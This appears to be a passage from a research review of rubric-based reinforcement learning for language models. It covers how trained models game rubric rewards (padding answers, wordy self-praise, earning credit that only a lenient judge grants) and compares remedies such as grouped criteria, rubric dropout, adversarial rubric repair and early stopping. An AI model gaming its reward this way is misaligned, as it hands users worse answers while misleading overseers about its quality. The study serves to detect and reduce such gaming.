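The experiment need not be very large. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 20 points and are independent, 100 pairs of files would give a standard error of 4 points for the extra loss. A true extra loss of 13 points would then be easy to detect, but one of 5 might not be. Two models working on 200 files would produce 400 memos, which experts could grade in about 100 hours at 15 minutes each. The company would also have to repeat the training several times, since a single run might by chance produce an unusually good or bad agent.

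## Changes to rubrics that reduce gaming

Researchers have tried changing how the software combines criteria, which criteria count at each step, what the rubric contains and when training stops. They tested these changes on ordinary prompts, so one can only infer from how each change works whether it would help after the fire at supplier Y.

### Groups that count only if every item holds

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric, which keeps what the criteria ask for but stops paying for each one separately. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each prompt, typically 20 to 30 of them, into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria:

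Reward = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K) ÷ (W₁ + … + W_K)

Here K is the number of groups, and W is the combined weight of a group's criteria. The verdict g is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and has none of the faults listed there, and 0 otherwise.

This changes what a single criterion is worth. If an answer meets each criterion independently of the others, then:

Gain from making a criterion more likely = increase in its probability × the group's share of the total weight × probability that the answer meets the rest of the group

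Suppose four of the six purchasing criteria form a group. Under the plain sum, making the agent ten percentage points more likely to name a trade-off always adds 1.7 points to the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 100. Under grouping, the same improvement adds 4.9 points if the memo meets each of the other three criteria 90 per cent of the time. If the chance of meeting one of those three is only 10 per cent, the gain falls to 0.5 points. Grouping therefore rewards naming a trade-off mainly when the memo is likely to meet the rest of the group.

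Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so each group also has a failure clause. The clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. In practice the judge reads one description of the group, including the clause, and returns a single verdict instead of multiplying separate ones.

The two memos about the insolvent supplier show why the clause matters. Memo E mentioned X's unpaid bills and recommended Y, but gave no third alternative or next step. Memo F left out the bills, recommended X and met all six criteria. Suppose the company puts frame, information, trade-offs and reasoning into one group, and alternatives and commitment into another. The first group's clause voids that group if the memo ignores a fact in the file that would change the recommendation.

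| Reward | Memo E | Memo F |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Groups | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Groups with the failure clause | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Grouping alone changes nothing, because memo F meets every item. The clause reverses the order of the two memos if the judge reads the file closely enough to find the bills. The result also depends on how the items are grouped. If the company had put alternatives in the larger group, memo E would score 0 and memo F would score 0.17.

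In the medical experiments, Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 for appropriateness when trained with ProRubric, compared with 26.0 when trained with the plain sum. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.8 and 29.5. Coverage did not get worse, and in the smaller model it rose from 32.1 to 35.0. The model now answered the user who wrote only "My baby has a fever" in 5,277 characters instead of 10,890, and its reply met both of the physicians' criteria.

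Training still did harm, since the untrained models scored 54.1 and 62.5. This is partly because the software still adds up the groups. For example, one training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 criteria form four groups with a total weight of 233. Recognising the emergency is worth 59 points. An answer that treats the case as non-urgent loses those points but can still earn the other 174, or 75 per cent of the total.

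Combining groups with a penalty for drifting from the starting model worked better. With a moderate penalty, the grouped reward reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, above the untrained model's coverage of 26.6. The plain sum with the same penalty reached only 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. According to the paper, such penalties restore appropriateness mainly by stopping the model from learning. That is true of the strongest penalty, but the moderate one looks like a reasonable compromise.

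After the fire, grouping the rubric items could make the scoring worse. A good memo would tell the manager to call the broker at once, give two alternatives and one decisive reason, and leave out delivery records. It would score 3 out of 6 under the plain sum but 0 under the grouped rubric, because each group contains an item that no longer applies. A broadly worded clause, such as "fails if the memo comes too late to act on", would at least stop a slow six-part memo from getting full marks.

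### One score for the whole checklist

A single judge rating for the whole checklist did just as well, with an appropriateness of 36.7. In the larger model it reached 47.6, slightly above the grouped reward. This method needs no regrouping, and its success agrees with the early result of Gunjal and colleagues, whose best variant also used a single overall rating.

Itemised scoring also has support. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025) for the claim that separately checkable items consistently outperform scalar reward models, which give an answer a single number without explicit criteria. The two findings are compatible, because a judge who rates the whole checklist still works from written criteria. Together, they support writing the criteria down, but not necessarily adding up the verdicts on each item.

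Separate verdicts are also easier to inspect. Developers need them to calculate an exploitation rate or identify which criterion an agent has learned to game. A developer could keep the verdicts for audits but use the overall rating as the reward.

The overall rating helped much less in science. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that weighing many demanding criteria at once, such as requirements for full derivations, overloads a judge.

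An overall rating has an advantage over the sum and the groups when a decision is unforeseen. A judge who considers the items together can recognise that a third alternative is pointless with only an hour left, which no fixed set of weights can express. It is uncertain whether judges would do this, since a judge given a checklist may just count the items.

### Dropping criteria at random

An agent can use the same trick to earn reward from a fixed criterion at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* makes that reward unreliable by leaving out a random share of the rubric's criteria at each step, usually 30 or 50 per cent, and calculating the reward from the rest. It always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging. Tests use every criterion.

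The software must score all answers to the same prompt on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO compares the answers with one another. If it scored one memo on alternatives and commitment and another on information and reasoning, the difference in their rewards would partly reflect which criteria were drawn. Sharing the selection also makes the total weight of the remaining criteria the same for every memo, so that weight cancels out when the algorithm calculates the advantages.

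The researchers explain the expected benefit with a little algebra. Let dᵢ be an answer's verdict on criterion i minus the group's average verdict, so that the answer's lead over the group is the sum of wᵢdᵢ. If the software drops each criterion independently with probability f, then:

Average lead = (1 − f) × lead under the full rubric

Variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + … + wₘ²dₘ²)

If two memos each have a total lead of 0.6 and f is 0.5, both have an average lead of 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.30 if the lead comes from one criterion, but only 0.12 if it comes equally from six. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from a memo with one trick than from a memo that is slightly better in every respect. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the trick is still rewarded on average.

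The table shows how much dropout raised the reference judge's score, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | HealthBench-Hard, 30% dropped | HealthBench-Hard, 50% dropped | ResearchQA, 30% dropped | ResearchQA, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | +1.0 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| 4 billion | +0.7 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

The gains on ResearchQA are fairly convincing because all six are positive, but those on HealthBench-Hard are less convincing. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical model was run again with 50 per cent of the rubric dropped, and it averaged 23.1 instead of 26.2. The score without dropout was 23.2, so the largest medical gain in the table disappeared in the repeat run. Dropping 60 per cent lowered the largest medical model's score by 0.5, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

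Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest science model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout still did better when training was extended to two full passes through the data, so it did more than briefly delay the decline.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. The rubric on children's elbow injuries has three criteria about the wider age range at risk. If the software drops each with probability one half, all three disappear only one time in eight, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same sentence. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together, so all three disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the two subjects and three model sizes. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of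 the two medical runs, and in the other pair of runs block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

Another approach is to give more weight to the most informative criteria. The researchers tested a modified version of POW3R, a method that raises the weight of criteria on which the answers in a group differ. The reference judge's score averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for training with no intervention, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted rose from 40.4 to 42.2 per cent. A likely reason is that answers differ most on the criteria that the agent is just learning to game, so reweighting speeds up the gaming. But this was only one run, and the 1.2-point difference in score is smaller than the gap between the two repeat runs.

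Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, so no selection from the purchasing list would include a check on whether the broker's parts fit. It might still help indirectly after the fire, because an agent that earns credit for a third alternative only half the time may be slower to form the habit of including one and may depend on it less.

### Penalties and one general criterion

If rubrics reward inclusion and neglect faults, the obvious remedy is to add criteria that penalize faults. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow instructions, penalizes tricks that models had already used. Mahmoud and colleagues report that its developers added criteria against the wordy self-evaluations that had fooled the judge. *Rubric Dropout* calls these a fixed set of negative criteria and objects that someone has to write them. For the purchasing agent, one such criterion might be "the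 memo praises its own thoroughness", with a weight of −1.

Such a list covers only known tricks. After the fire, it would still penalise self-praise, but it wouldn't penalise wasting 50 minutes on a third quote unless someone had anticipated that too.

A broader criterion avoids having to list every fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one to every medical checklist, requiring the answer to respond to the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It carried as much weight as an average group. Appropriateness rose under all three ways of combining the criteria:

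| Reward | Original checklist | With the general criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 44.1 |

These gains came without a loss of coverage, as measured by the main judge. They somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness. The researchers therefore don't count the new criterion as part of ProRubric.

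They also tested what made the training judge fail an answer on this criterion. The judge failed 54.0 per cent of the untrained model's answers. Adding extra terms from the rubric to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7 per cent, but deleting each answer's most important sentence raised it only to 57.1 per cent. The criterion therefore discourages padding but does almost nothing about missing advice. Many of the failures were also undeserved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the untrained model's answers and overturned 52 per cent of them.

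This criterion still makes sense after the fire, unlike a list of known tricks. A short message telling the manager to call the broker would satisfy it, but a full comparison of suppliers would not. However, if the message left out the question of whether the parts fit, the judge would probably not notice.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes in a rubric before an agent can learn them. A language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. The attack succeeds if one judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which assesses quality, confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.

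Another model then repairs the rubric. The system accepts the repair only if the bad answer fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria remain. The attacker then targets the repaired rubric. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The answer gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the capital's name, so the repair adds a check of its location. Memo F would be a successful attack on the purchasing rubric, and the repair might require memos to address any sign that the recommended supplier could fail.

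The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model gave the better answer the higher score 70.1 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. After the attacks and repairs, this rose to 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one set of tests.

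The attacker had to write answers that met the rubric but had a deliberate defect. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when it described possible defects instead of writing an answer, and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect.

The improvement carried over to training but was smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 real user queries, using either their repaired rubrics or other machine-written ones. The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. They raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9 per cent to 33.6, compared with 30.2 for the directly written rubrics and 32.4 for the strongest competitor. Another competitor was slightly ahead without the length correction but fell to 31.9 with it, so the repaired rubrics seem to encourage less padding. This evidence is indirect because the researchers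 did not track false credit during training.

The method takes a lot of computation because every prompt needs several rounds of calls to a language model, and the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. It has an important advantage for unforeseen decisions, because the attacker can invent a failure that no agent has yet produced. But the attacker only invents answers, so to prepare for an event such as a fire, the company would also need something that changes the supplier files. The published tests did not include that.

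### Rewriting the rubric during training

Other methods base criteria on what the agent does. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training agents to write long research reports, keeps its initial criteria and adds new ones during training. According to *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), DR Tulu uses GPT-4.1 to compare the agent's current answers and write criteria that capture the differences. The new criteria join a pool, from which the system removes uninformative ones.

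Guan and colleagues train the agent to write the new criteria itself. For each prompt, it writes eight answers and four candidate sets of criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are false, redundant or unsupported, and a separate frozen judge applies the rest to the answers. The agent earns reward for criteria that are not rejected, distinguish between the answers and rank them much as the other candidate sets do. The system stores up to ten new criteria per prompt for later steps and can retire a criterion once every answer satisfies it.

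They compared this with a fixed rubric and with a rubric revised by an untrained model of the same size as the agent. The scores are averages over five tests of medicine, writing and science:

| Training reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed rubric | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Revised by an untrained model | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Revised by the agent, with training in writing criteria | 56.3 | 61.1 |

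Revising the rubric helped little unless the new criteria were good. On HealthBench, the smaller model averaged 38.9 over three runs with the fixed rubric, 39.5 with revisions from the untrained model, 42.3 with revisions from GPT-4.1 in the style of *DR Tulu*, and 45.1 when it wrote its own revisions.

People also compared the agent's answers with those from the GPT-4.1 version on 50 medical prompts. They preferred the agent's answers overall in 48 per cent of cases and the other version's in 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent's clearest advantages were in conciseness and relevance, which ordinary rubric training tends to damage.

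An agent that writes its own marking scheme could write a bad one, so the validity check is crucial. Human annotators found that 5 per cent of the criteria in the final pools for 20 medical prompts were invalid. In a run without the check, 39 per cent were invalid, and the model's score on a Chinese medical test fell below the untrained model's.

*RARE* changes less at a time. It replaces a criterion only when every sampled answer gets full marks on it, since such a criterion has no influence on the comparison. It keeps criteria that every answer fails, because they may describe something the agent still has to learn. A language model proposes a replacement based on differences between the current answers, and the judge scores those same answers again before the update. If all eight purchasing memos list three alternatives, the replacement might give a memo full marks only if each alternative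 is one the factory could adopt.

The researchers trained models to write video scripts and averaged the scores over four runs. Models trained with fixed rubrics scored 72.0. Replacement criteria aimed at observed flaws raised this to 75.8, compared with 74.0 for criteria aimed at desirable qualities and 74.6 for a mixture. This is the best controlled evidence so far that, at least for scripts, criteria about flaws are more useful than additional criteria about content. One reservation is that GPT-5.4 wrote the revisions and graded the final scripts. However, it had also written the fixed rubrics, and human comparisons also favoured the flaw-based version.

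An adapted version of *DR Tulu*'s method scored 70.4 in this test, below the fixed rubrics, although a similar adaptation had helped in the medical experiment. Neither test reproduced the full system, which also trains search and citation. Revising the rubric had only a small effect on agents in unfamiliar apps. Together, these results suggest that changing the rubric during training is not reliably better than keeping it fixed.

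Even when revision works, it can correct only failures that have already appeared in the agent's answers. The purchasing agent could train for months on ordinary files without any answer showing that the rubric is useless in a fire. Revision would be a good way to adapt once fires or similar emergencies appeared, but it would come too late to prevent the damage from the first one.

Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure. If the reward is 0.80 in March and 0.80 in June under a stricter rubric, the agent may have improved, but the scores don't show by how much. If the new rubric is different but not stricter, the scores don't show whether the agent improved at all. Guan and colleagues therefore keep the initial criteria unchanged and plot scores on those, and *RARE* grades the final scripts on 12 fixed measures. Fixed measures work best when the agent isn't rewarded for them,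 because it may otherwise learn to game them too.

### Better judges and knowing when to stop

Reducing some gaming requires a better judge rather than a better rubric. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a strong judge with 120 billion parameters kept exploitation low. It agreed with the reference panel on 92 per cent of verdicts, and a 20-billion-parameter version agreed on 90 to 91 per cent. The smaller version costs less to run and may offer much of the same protection, but the researchers did not train with it.

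A reference judge can also check the agent periodically during training and show when to stop. This may help more than changing the rubric. For the largest science model in *Rubric Dropout*, dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, but the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5. Keeping the model from that peak would have gained 17 points over the ordinary run's late average. The training judge could not have identified the peak, because its score kept rising.

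Reference judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the agent itself. The self-internalization gap compares how the agent writes with and without the rubric in its instructions. The agent first writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The software then calculates how probable the agent finds each word or part of a word in those answers, once with the rubric and once without it:

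Gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because the answers were written with the rubric in the prompt and are more probable when the agent can see it. Suppose the average log-probability per word is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. The gap is then −0.3, so a typical word is about 74 per cent as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the agent writes more as it would with the rubric, even when it can't see it.

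In each of the four main training runs, the gap rose and fell with the reference panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap peaked midway through training, while the training judge's reward was still rising. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, which is close enough to give a useful warning but is a rough guide in a run of 450 steps.

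The gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The agent had learned to satisfy a rubric that rewarded the wrong things, and a reference judge that applies the same rubric can't detect that. Stopping early gives limited protection, since more than half of the damage from the plain sum came within the first 50 steps.

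To detect that kind of failure, a company needs reviewers who judge the decision without the checklist. It could have experienced buyers read a small sample of memos at each checkpoint, including a few about emergencies that the rubric's writers never considered.
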